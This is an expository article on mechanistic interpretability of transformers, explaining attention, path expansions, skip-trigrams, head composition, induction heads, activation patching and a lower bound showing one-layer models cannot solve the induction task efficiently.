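# Can Transformer Computation Be Explained in Pairs or in Steps?

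## What attention computes and what it would mean to take it apart

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, usually pieces of text, by passing information directly between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and almost every large language model now uses a version of it. A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to establish which quantities such a model computes to get from text to prediction, in what order, and from what.

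Transformers are hard to explain because, in every layer, each token can draw on many others, and how much it takes from any one of them depends on what else is in the text. People who want an explanation usually hope for something simpler, such as a score for each word or a short chain of steps. Whether such a simple account can be true to the computation, or at least close enough to be useful, depends on the kind of account and how one checks it, and both of these depend on what attention computes.

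### The parts of a transformer

A language model starts by replacing each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The 2017 model used vectors of 512 numbers, and large models can use tens of thousands. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each one to encode the token's position, so that the model could use word order.

From there on, the model keeps one running vector at each token position. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, calls this vector the residual stream. It compares the stream to a communication channel because the stream does no processing itself, and the layers affect one another only through what they add to it and read from it. After the last layer, the model multiplies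 the vector by one more matrix to get a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP. The heads work in parallel, each copying information from some positions to others. The MLP handles every position separately, so attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At each position, the MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets the negative numbers in the result to zero, and multiplies by another matrix. Newer models often replace the zeroing with a smoother function that has a similar effect. Each half of Vaswani and colleagues' translation model has six layers, with eight heads in each attention step. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

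When a transformer generates text from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the scores are converted into weights, which makes those weights zero. A text of n tokens therefore gives each head n(n + 1)/2 permitted pairs, which is 6 for three tokens and 500,500 for a thousand. Attention is often called "fully connected", which is accurate for the half of the 2017 model that read the source sentence, where every position could draw on every other. A model doesn't need every connection that the mask permits. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that models with extra training towards sparse attention needed between 5.4 and 97 times fewer connections to account for 90% of a prediction.

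### One head, step by step

Take a single head, and write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at position i. The head multiplies this vector by three matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. To decide how much position i should draw on position j, it compares the query of i with the key of j:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{x_i^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

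This is the attention score. The number $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the 2017 model, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total over all visible positions:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights for position i are all positive and sum to one; together they form its attention pattern. Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ brings the result back to the size of the residual stream:

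$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues instead described this last step as joining the results of all heads end to end and multiplying the resulting vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the outputs, so each head in a layer adds a separate term to the residual stream.

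The four matrices appear in these formulas only as two products. The QK circuit, $W_Q^{T} W_K$, takes two vectors and returns a score that determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, takes the vector at the attended position and returns what the head writes. The QK circuit affects the output only through the weight $A_{ij}$, which scales what the OV circuit returns. Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model without MLP layers once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because the model's only non-linearity is in computing the attention weights (leaving aside layer normalization, a rescaling step that real models apply before each layer).

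To see how softmax affects that choice, suppose a head has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three visible tokens. The third score then rises to 2 while the other two stay the same.

| Token | Score | Weight | New score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Second | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Third | 0 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.42 |

The first token loses more than a third of its weight even though its score stays the same. This happens because a score depends on one pair of positions, while a weight also depends on every competing pair. But before rounding, the first weight is 2.72 times the second in both cases, since the common divisor cancels and leaves $e^{2-1}$. The ratio of two tokens' weights therefore depends only on their two scores.

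More generally, a head's output is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are each sums of terms for single pairs. The fraction as a whole is not such a sum, so the computation is close to pairwise but not exactly pairwise.

A pair of positions corresponds to a pair of tokens only in the first layer, where $x_j$ represents just the token at position j. By the second layer, the vector at position 5 may already hold information that a head copied from position 2, so a score between positions 9 and 5 can also depend on the token at position 2.

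### Four kinds of explanation

The plainest account of a model's output is additive. It gives each token one number, and the numbers sum to the output, or to the output minus a constant:

$$f(\text{text}) \approx b + \sum_j \varphi_j$$

It is easy to give such an account of a single text, since one can always find numbers with the right total. Changing the text tests the account. In "the film was not good", the effect of "good" on a verdict about the film depends on "not", so a number for "good" that fits this sentence will be wrong for "the film was good". The attention example is similar. Each token contributes separately while the weights are held fixed, but a new score for one token changes what the others contribute. There is also a formal proof that a transformer can behave like an additive model only to a limited extent.

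A pairwise explanation over tokens adds a term $\varphi_{jk}$ for each pair, so that "not" and "good" get a joint number. Zucker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Rates for Learning Pairwise Interactions in Attention-Style Models*, study a model of this form, in which the output at each position is an average of one unknown function applied to pairs of tokens. They prove that the function can be recovered from these averages, without observing its value for any individual pair, and that the error shrinks with more data at a rate set by the function's smoothness. Within certain bounds, neither the number of tokens nor the dimension of their vectors changes that rate. This is encouraging for attempts to recover pairwise terms from totals. But the model has a single layer and takes a plain average where a transformer uses softmax, so a pair's term does not depend on any third token.

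Pairwise explanations can also pair parts of the model instead of tokens. Each term then describes the effect of one part on another, such as an early attention head on a later one, or one feature on another. A feature is a direction in the model's vectors that represents a recognizable property of the text. A set of parts and links that accounts for a behaviour is called a circuit. A circuit can capture interactions among more than two tokens, even though each link joins only two parts. For example, if a late head's key contains information that an early head copied from another token, the late head's score involves three tokens.

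Sequential explanations describe intermediate results that the model computes in order, each from the one before. The order could run along the text, as when a reader updates a picture of the situation word by word, or through the layers. Within one pass, a transformer must compute its layers in order, but it does not have to work through the text from left to right. Vaswani and colleagues stress that an attention layer connects all positions in a constant number of successive operations, whereas recurrent networks, the main design before transformers, need a number that grows with the length of the text.

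The layers run in a fixed order, and some experiments show computation proceeding in steps across them. According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Stolfo and colleagues found that language models doing arithmetic use attention to carry the relevant information from early to late layers. But layer order only limits the order of steps and doesn't fully determine it. Because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, a late layer can still read the original token, and two late layers may work independently on the same early result.

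These accounts can be judged by four standards. The strictest is exactness, which means that the explanation is algebraically equal to the computation on every input. A weaker standard is predictive accuracy. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Causal tests are harder to pass than prediction on ordinary texts, because the explanation must correctly predict what happens when an experimenter changes something inside the model. The explanation must also be brief, because the full list of a model's weights meets the other three standards but is too long for anyone to learn from.

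*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists a similar set of demands to balance: faithfulness, legibility and coverage. The balance matters because legible accounts are easy to find. Sharkey and colleagues note that one can often find a plausible interpretation of an arbitrary direction in a network's vectors by looking at the inputs that score highest on it.

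### Patching, probes and features

The standard causal test is activation patching, in which an experimenter replaces one of a model's internal values with its value from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, but replaces one value, such as the output of a single MLP layer, with the corresponding saved value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carried information about the landmark. The experimenter repeats this for every layer, or for every head and position.

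The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model represents the language of the text. The experiment would not detect any part that behaves identically on both prompts, such as one that represents that the answer should be a place.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying values from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether those values are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two tests can give different results. If a later part needs both A and B, disrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back but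 disrupting one has no effect, so an experimenter who only disrupts parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Single patches thus have the same problem as single scores for words. Path patching partly solves this by sending the replaced value to only one chosen later part, so the experimenter can tell whether A affects the output directly or through B. All of these results depend on the method used. In experiments on models of up to six billion parameters, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the effect could lead to different conclusions.

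It is easier to find out whether a model's internal vectors contain a particular piece of information. To do this, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some quantity from the vectors, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. They need to have thought of the quantity in advance and to have texts labeled with it. If the probe does well on new texts, the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues list this as one of the method's two main problems, because probes detect only correlations and an explanation needs causes. A probe result is therefore much stronger evidence that the model uses the information if the experimenter also alters the quantity and the model's output changes to match.

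Researchers can look for features without choosing the quantity beforehand. Neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP layer, are poor candidates for features because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. The leading hypothesis for why this happens is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. This is possible because only a few features are active at any moment, so their directions can overlap without too much interference.

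Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this. Each is a small two-layer network that expands an internal vector into a much longer list of numbers and then rebuilds the vector from that list. It is trained to rebuild the vector accurately while keeping most of the list at zero. Each entry in the list corresponds to one direction, and researchers examine the texts that activate it to work out what it represents.

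The reconstructions are imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues report that when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's own vectors with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Their other objection matters more for the present question. They argue that the features describe what passes between a model's mechanisms, and that the mechanisms themselves still need explaining. A list of active features provides the terms for an explanation, but finding the links between those features takes further analysis and interventions.

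### Two opposed expectations

Elhage and colleagues (2021) aimed to reverse engineer transformers as a programmer might reverse engineer compiled software. For small models without MLP layers, they multiplied out the computation into a sum of paths from input tokens to the output. They argued that every term in the one-layer case is "tractable to understand" and that one can reason about it independently of the rest. Their argument depends on the structure described above, in which heads add their outputs and the QK circuit separates cleanly from the OV circuit.

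"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" predicts that its methods will explain some, probably small, portions of large language models. The non-linear step in an MLP layer blocks the expansion, and MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many heads also interact with MLP layers, so we can understand less than a third of the parameters through attention alone.

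Zhang (2025), in *Attention Is Not What You Need*, starts from the same formulas but expects the opposite. Zhang describes attention as "tensor lifting". For a text of L tokens, each head in each layer turns a row of vectors into an L × L table of pairwise weights, so the model's effective state includes all these tables as well as the vectors. Zhang grants that one table is easy to plot, but argues that no known small set of explicit quantities, or invariants, summarizes the combined effect of all heads and layers. Zhang therefore calls the operation "mathematically non-traceable" and holds that depth and parameter count are only part of why large transformers are hard to interpret.

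Zhang argues for this claim but does not prove it. A small set of invariants could exist even though nobody has an obvious one. The size of the tables is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their entries can't vary independently. With a thousand tokens and keys and queries of 64 numbers each, a head's table has a million cells, but all of them are computed from 128,000 numbers, which two fixed matrices produce from the residual stream.

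The paper's experiments instead test whether a language model can do without attention. Zhang replaced attention with a mechanism that combines tokens at a few fixed distances, again in pairs, and represents each pair as a plane in a 32-dimensional space. On the small text collection Wikitext-2, models of 13 to 18 million parameters had a perplexity 10 to 15% higher than transformers of the same size (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). In *Attention Is Not All You Need*, a reproduction, alphaXiv (2026) found a gap of 45% between the best model of each type. Zhang did not study whether the new models are easier to interpret, leaving that to future work.

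The two expectations conflict less than their wording suggests. Elhage and colleagues are talking about whether each term is clear on its own, and Zhang about whether the summary is short. Both would be right if the sum had billions of terms and each one was clear, but the explanation would then be of little use. It becomes useful if a few terms account for most of a given behaviour. Whether they do depends on the weights a particular model has learned, so we can't tell from the formula for attention alone.

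## Small attention-only models written out as sums of paths

It is easiest to check whether a few terms can account for a model's behaviour when the model is small enough to write out in full. Elhage and colleagues trained several such models on ordinary text, with zero, one or two attention layers and no MLPs. Each attention layer typically had 12 heads, with 64-dimensional queries and keys, and the models had a context length of 2,048 tokens.

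The model with no layers computes its logits as $W_U e_i$, where $e_i$ is the vector for the current token, at position i, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns that vector into logits. The formula uses only the current token, so the best this model can do is learn how often one token follows another, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". This is a bigram model, and one table of token pairs describes it completely.

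### One layer: a direct path and a term for each head

Adding one attention layer means adding what each head writes to the residual stream before the last matrix acts on it:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U\Big(e_i + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, e_j\Big)$$

Here h runs over the heads and $A^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head h gives to position j. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so the bracket opens up:

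$$\text{logits}_i = \underbrace{W_U e_i}_{\text{direct path}} + \sum_h \underbrace{\sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_O^h W_V^h\, e_j}_{\text{path through head } h}$$

This is the path expansion. The first formula lists the operations layer by layer, while the second lists the routes from input to output, of which there are 13 in a model with 12 heads. The direct path is the bigram model again, although in practice it mostly covers word pairs that the heads do not. *Some Structures in Transformer Architectures* (Menon, 2025) derives the same sum step by step and splits each head's term into a "move" factor and a "process" factor. The move factor is the weight $A^h_{ij}$, which moves information from position j to position i, and the process factor is the product of matrices, which determines how that information affects the logits.

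The sum of paths is exact, apart from layer normalization, but the attention weights in it change with the text. The logits are linear in the tokens only when the attention patterns are frozen at their recorded values.

Suppose a head gives weight 0.5 to "keep", and attending fully to "keep" would add 4 to the logit of "mind". That path then contributes 2. If we replace "keep" with "bear", which would add 3 under full attention, the contribution becomes 1.5 with frozen patterns. In the real model, "bear" also gets its own attention score, which might raise its weight to 0.8 and the contribution to 2.4, while every other token the head can see loses weight. The expansion therefore correctly explains how the model gets from a given set of attention patterns to a prediction, but we need a separate account of where the patterns come from.

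In a one-layer model, the attention score between two positions depends on the tokens there, through $e_i^T W_Q^T W_K e_j$, and on the positions themselves. These models add position information only when they compute queries and keys, so position affects where a head attends but not what it copies.

### Reading the terms as skip-trigrams

After this rewriting, two tables describe each head, and both have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives the score between a current token and an earlier one. The OV table gives the change in the logit of each possible next token if the head attends fully to an earlier token. Together the tables link three tokens: an earlier token (the "source"), the current token (the "destination"), and the next token. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram, because any amount of text may lie between the source and the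 destination.

To find skip-trigrams, they searched the tables for large entries. These are three of the examples they found, which Menon reproduces:

| Source | Destinations that attend to it | Next tokens it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | are, looks, is | perfect, super, absolute |
| large | contains, using, specify | large, small, very, huge |
| two | One, has | two, three, four, five |

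For example, if "two" appears earlier in the text, a later "has" makes "two" or "three" more likely to come next. Most of the examples involve copying: the head raises the probability of the token it attends to, and attends to it only from places where that token could plausibly come next. Some make sense only with outside knowledge. One head links "Israel", then "K", to "nes", as in the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

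Other entries reflect how the tokenizer splits words. The name "Ralph" is a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". A few heads depend mainly on position, such as one that attends to the current or previous token.

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to measure copying over a whole table. An eigenvector of an OV table is a weighted group of tokens that the table only scales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the eigenvalue is positive, the group raises its own logits. A random table should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, but in 10 of the 12 heads of a one-layer model, the positive ones dominated strongly enough to suggest copying. This is good evidence of copying on average, though a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower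 some tokens' own logits.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. The tables are highly redundant, as *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of reading notes, points out, because their rank is only the head's internal size, 64 or 128. With a size of 64, two thinner matrices with a total of 6.4 million numbers generate the whole OV table. That is still far too many numbers for anyone to hold in mind. The one-layer model contains no unknown algorithm, but nobody has a summary of it. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of it to that of someone who has the weights of a giant linear regression, or who knows how to query a large database.

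A single entry can also be misleading. A head may have a zero where you would expect a large number because another head already has that effect. Scores in the QK table also can't be directly compared across destinations, because softmax normalizes the scores for each query separately.

### Keep in mind, keep at bay

Writing each head as two tables also explains a class of errors that would look strange from outside. English has the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A model should therefore raise "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". This is a relation among three tokens, but a head can represent it only as a product of two relations between pairs:

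$$f(\text{source},\text{destination},\text{next}) = f_1(\text{source},\text{destination})\; f_2(\text{source},\text{next})$$

The first factor is the attention weight and the second is the entry in the OV table. Suppose "in" gives "keep" a weight of 0.6 and "at" gives it 0.5, and that attending fully to "keep" adds 5 to "mind" and 4 to "bay". The head then makes these changes:

| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
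|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| keep … at | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The two rows are proportional whatever the four numbers are. If the head raises both correct phrases, it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues call these errors "bugs" and report seeing them often. They add that the arrangement is probably a good tradeoff for the model overall. A full table of triples for this vocabulary would have 125 trillion entries.

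Other parts of the model can compensate for the error. The direct path could lower the logit of "bay" after every "in", which would rarely hurt predictions because "in bay" is rare. The model could also use two heads, one that attends to "keep" only from "in" and raises the logit of "mind", and another that attends to it only from "at" and raises the logit of "bay". *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that a single head's OV circuit receives only the source token, so it cannot distinguish skip-trigrams that share one. A model that gave each of these skip-trigrams its own head would soon run out of heads.

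Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much these errors reduced the model's accuracy. Still, the example is useful because one can predict a specific mistake from the weights alone and then look for it in the model's output.

### When sources compete for attention

Menon states as a theorem that a one-layer attention-only model is an ensemble of a bigram model and skip-trigrams. The proof writes the logits as a sum of terms, each for one source and one destination. But each term contains the attention weight $A^h_{ij}$, which depends on every token the head can see. This dependence, which Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, matters because it lets one layer compute things that no sum of skip-trigrams can.

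Suppose a model reads one of four short reviews, "very good", "not bad", "not good" or "very bad", followed by a colon, and must predict "praise" after the first two and "complaint" after the last two. A skip-trigram model can't do this for all four. The current token is always the colon, so the model can only add one number for the first word and one for the second. Let v, n, g and b be the amounts that "very", "not", "good" and "bad" add to the score for "praise" relative to "complaint". Then v + g and n + b must be positive, and n + g and v + b must be negative. But both pairs add up to v + n + g + b, which can't be both positive and negative. The direct path adds the same constant to all four scores, so it doesn't help.

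Two attention heads can reverse the verdict on "good" or "bad" when "not" replaces "very". The first head gives "not" a score of 20, "good" and "bad" a score of 10, and every other word 0. When "not" is present, the head puts nearly all its weight there and writes nothing. When "not" is absent, it attends to "good" or "bad" and writes "praise" for "good" or "complaint" for "bad". The second head does the same with "very" in place of "not", but writes "complaint" for "good" and "praise" for "bad". Each head's OV table handles "good" and "bad" independently of the other words, and the interaction comes entirely from the words competing for attention in the softmax.

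The two tables per head contain everything the model computes, but looking only at their largest entries may not reveal it. In this example, "not" switches off the first head, but its entry in that head's OV table is zero, so it looks unimportant. Finding out how much trained models depend on such competition requires real texts as well as the tables.

### Two layers and three kinds of composition

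With a second layer, heads can use what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-, K- or V-composition, depending on whether the later head uses it to compute its queries, keys or values. Two heads don't always compose, because a head with 64 dimensions reads and writes only a small part of a residual stream with 768, and the two can easily use separate parts.

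V-composition is the simplest to write down. Expanding the product of two layers with the patterns frozen gives the direct path, a term for each head in either layer, and a new term for each pair of heads:

$$\sum_{j} \big(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big)_{ij}\; W_U\, W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\, e_j$$

where $W_{OV}$ is short for $W_O W_V$. Head $h_1$ copies something from position j to some position k, and head $h_2$ copies the result from k to i. The product of the two patterns adds up all the possible stops k. If both heads put a weight of 0.9 on the previous token, the pair puts 0.81 on the token two back.

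The new term has the same form as the term for a single head, with one matrix for how much information to move and one for what to write, so Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. If one head finds the subject of a clause and another goes back to the previous clause, together they could attend to the subject of the previous clause. Virtual heads could also suit small jobs, such as noting whether a text is in the past tense, because ordinary heads are rather large units for these and a deep model has many more virtual heads than real ones.

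Q- and K-composition change the scores from which the second head computes its pattern, and those scores affect the output only after passing through a softmax. The result is a different $A^{h_2}$ rather than an extra term in the sum for the logits, so Q- and K-composition don't produce virtual heads. When an experimenter freezes the patterns, the frozen values already include all the effects of Q- and K-composition. Those effects can be seen only by expanding the score itself.

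Let $u^g_i$ be what head g of the first layer wrote at position i. The vector that a second-layer head reads there is $e_i$ plus the sum of these, so its score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big(e_i + \sum_g u^g_i\Big)^{T} W_Q^T W_K \Big(e_j + \sum_g u^g_j\Big)$$

Multiplying out the two brackets gives four groups of terms:

| What the head compares | Composition | Terms with 12 heads |
|---|---|---|
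| The current token with the token at j | none | 1 |
| What an earlier head wrote at i with the token at j | Q | 12 |
| The current token with what an earlier head wrote at j | K | 12 |
| What earlier heads wrote at i and at j | Q and K | 144 |

Each $u$ is itself a weighted sum over the tokens that the earlier head attended to. A K-composition term, for example, equals

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{k\le j} A^g_{jk}\; e_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, W_{OV}^g\, e_k$$

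This compares the current token with tokens at positions k, even though the result affects how much the head attends to position j. Each term still involves only two tokens once the first layer's attention patterns are fixed. But the head can now attend to a token based on what came near it, which no head in a one-layer model can do.

Elhage and colleagues tested which heads compose in one two-layer model by multiplying the matrix through which a later head reads by the matrix through which an earlier head writes. They compared the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices, then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. The original figure showed only K-composition, all of it involving the same first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token.

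That figure was wrong. The group's software library for speeding up such calculations treated AB and BA as interchangeable when computing the size of a matrix product. The two products have the same eigenvalues, but their sizes can differ. As a result, the code measured whether a later head built its queries in the same part of the residual stream that the earlier head had written to. This overlap is expected of the mechanism the group was looking for, so the figure made that mechanism stand out and hid other composition. The corrected figure still shows the strong link to the previous-token head, but it shows more composition elsewhere. Two of the second-layer heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

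### Counting paths and measuring them

In every layer, a path either continues along the residual stream or goes through one of the heads. A model with L layers of H heads, no MLPs and frozen attention patterns therefore has $(1+H)^L$ paths to the logits. Two layers of 12 heads give 169 paths: the direct path, 24 through one head and 144 through two. Twelve layers of 12 heads, as in the smallest version of GPT-2, give about 23 trillion, more than three quarters of which go through at least eleven heads. These counts leave out the expansion of the attention scores, which already has 169 terms for every head in the second layer.

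The number of paths is no problem if the long ones hardly matter. Since a path is a term in an equation and not a value stored anywhere in the model, one can't simply set it to zero. Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove all paths above a given length by running the model several times on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save what each head computes, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the output, and the loss (the error in predicting the next token) shows how well it does alone.
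3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. Those outputs came from heads that saw only the original tokens, so the logits now contain all paths through at most one head.
4. Repeat. Every further run admits paths that are one head longer.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of paths of one length. In a two-layer model, the process ends once paths through two heads are added, because the sum is then complete.

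Paths through two heads, called virtual heads, had only a small effect on this model's predictions, which came mostly from the direct path and the single heads. After dividing the single-head terms by layer, Elhage and colleagues concluded that the second-layer heads were the most worth studying.

Only 25 of the 169 terms carry most of the prediction, which makes a short explanation more feasible. But the method can't detect the value of a head that only helps other heads decide where to attend. In every run, the second-layer heads use attention patterns from the intact model, so they benefit from Q- and K-composition even when the run has removed the outputs that made those patterns possible. A first-layer head could therefore seem dispensable in this test even though the best second-layer heads depend on it entirely, and something close to this happens in this model.

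### An induction head, step by step

The second-layer heads that compose with the previous-token head all search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Elhage and colleagues call them induction heads.

Consider the text "blue cup red blue", with a special start token in front. An induction head should predict "cup".

In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies the token there. At "cup" it writes a record of "blue", at "red" a record of "cup", and at the second "blue" a record of "red". The residual stream at "cup" still contains "cup", and it also contains the information that "blue" came before it, in a different part of the vector.

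In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the last position from the token "blue". It computes its keys from the records that the first head left. Suppose that a match scores 8, a mismatch scores 0 and the start token always scores 4:

| Position | Token | Record of the previous token | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | none | 4 | 0.018 |
| 2 | blue | start | 0 | less than 0.001 |
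| 3 | cup | blue | 8 | 0.981 |
| 4 | red | cup | 0 | less than 0.001 |
| 5 | blue | red | 0 | less than 0.001 |

The head attends to position 3. Its values come from the original token there, and its OV circuit copies that token, so the logit of "cup" rises.

The start token gives the head somewhere to attend when nothing matches. At "red", no earlier token is the same, so the start token scores 4 and every other token scores 0. The start token gets an attention weight of about 0.95. Its value is small, so the head adds almost nothing.

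The important term in the expansion of the induction head's attention score comes from K-composition with the previous-token head. It compares position 5 with position 2, and the result determines how much the induction head attends to position 3. This involves three tokens, although the circuit consists of two heads and one link between them. A path through the induction head alone would correctly show that "cup" at position 3 raises the logit of "cup" at position 5, but it wouldn't explain why the head attended to position 3.

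Elhage and colleagues draw a similar lesson about attention patterns in general. An induction head's pattern is informative by itself, since one can explain many predictions by naming the earlier token the head attended to, but the previous-token head's pattern reveals almost nothing about why that head matters. They also warn against judging tokens by how much a tiny change in them would alter the output. When the induction head already puts almost all its attention on one token, such a change barely affects its attention weights, so the earlier "blue" would get a low score even though the match depends on it.

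"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tests its account of induction heads in two ways. The first test used sequences of random tokens, repeated three times. Patterns in ordinary English could not help the model there, but the heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy. The second test examined the weights. If the account is right, the K-composition term should match a token with itself and the OV circuit should copy, so both matrices should have mainly positive eigenvalues. In all the induction heads, both matrices had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues. This supports the account because the heads were first noticed for their large composition, and a large product need not have positive eigenvalues.

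The simple version doesn't cover all such heads. The corrected composition figure implies that two of them also use information about several preceding tokens, and other two-layer models develop heads that match longer stretches of text. Models that store position information in the residual stream could also produce the same behaviour with another algorithm. Neither of the two tests changes one link inside the model to see whether the prediction fails. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) takes up this kind of test. It expresses a hypothesis about induction heads in an attention-only transformer as a set of paths, then uses patching to check and refine it.

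### Why one layer is not enough

The one-layer heads that completed "R" with "alph" did something similar, but only for words whose pieces they had learned to link in training. They could not look up what had followed an arbitrary token earlier in the text. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a single layer must be very large to do this for long texts.

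The proof turns the task into a game between two people. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number between 1 and k and must name the bit at that position in her string. Alice may send Bob one message, but Bob can't reply. Because Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, her message must contain at least k bits of information.

Now the two build a text for the transformer. Alice's bits occupy every second position. Before each bit, Bob puts a 0, except before the bit that Bob wants, where Bob puts a question mark. The text ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the text is

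$$0\;\,1\;\,?\;\,0\;\,0\;\,1\;\,?$$

A model that solves the induction task finds the earlier question mark and outputs the token after it, here 0, which is the bit Bob wants.

If the model has one layer, Alice can help Bob run it with a short message. A head's output at the last position is a fraction, and its numerator and denominator are both sums over positions, so the two can divide them:

$$\frac{N_{\text{Alice}} + N_{\text{Bob}}}{D_{\text{Alice}} + D_{\text{Bob}}}$$

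The last token is always a question mark, so Alice knows the query. Each key and value depends only on the token at its own position and on the position itself, so Alice can compute both of Alice's sums without knowing Bob's number. For each head Alice sends the ratio $N_{\text{Alice}}/D_{\text{Alice}}$, a vector of m numbers, and the logarithm of $D_{\text{Alice}}$. Bob adds the missing parts and finishes the computation. With h heads and p bits of precision, the message has at most $C\,h\,m\,p$ bits for some constant C. But it must have at least k bits, and the text has n = 2k + 1 tokens, so

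$$h\,m\,p \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

A one-layer model must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the text. The proof holds for any function that turns the attention output into a prediction, so an MLP after the attention layer would not help.

The argument fails for two layers because, after the first layer, the vector at the position of one of Alice's bits can also contain the symbol Bob put before it, so Alice can no longer compute that vector's key alone. Sanford and colleagues cite a two-layer construction by Bietti and colleagues that uses one head per layer and vectors of a fixed size, with precision that needs to grow only with the logarithm of n.

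The theorem concerns how the required model size grows with input length, so it doesn't rule out every one-layer model of practical size. With 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits of precision, the product $h\,m\,p$ is about 147,000, far above the 2,048 tokens that the models of Elhage and colleagues could take as input. Training may still fail to find a one-layer solution at that size. Sanford and colleagues report that Bietti and colleagues had difficulty training one layer to do the task but succeeded with two.

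*Attention with Markov* finds a similar difference between single-layer and deeper models on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. Transformers with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads that used the text itself to estimate which token follows which. Single-layer models learned the fixed probabilities of the training process, and often got stuck predicting each token's overall frequency.

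The proof also relies on limited precision, since otherwise Alice could pack any number of bits into one number. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, proves the first lower bound for one softmax layer without that limit. The bound applies to two other tasks, including function composition, where the model must apply one function to the result of another.

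### Where the expansion stops

This method is hard to apply to ordinary language models mostly because of what Elhage and colleagues left out. Layer normalization, the smaller omission, divides the residual stream before each layer by a number that depends on the text, so each path through that layer gets an extra factor. All paths through the same layer share this factor, but paths through different layers become harder to compare.

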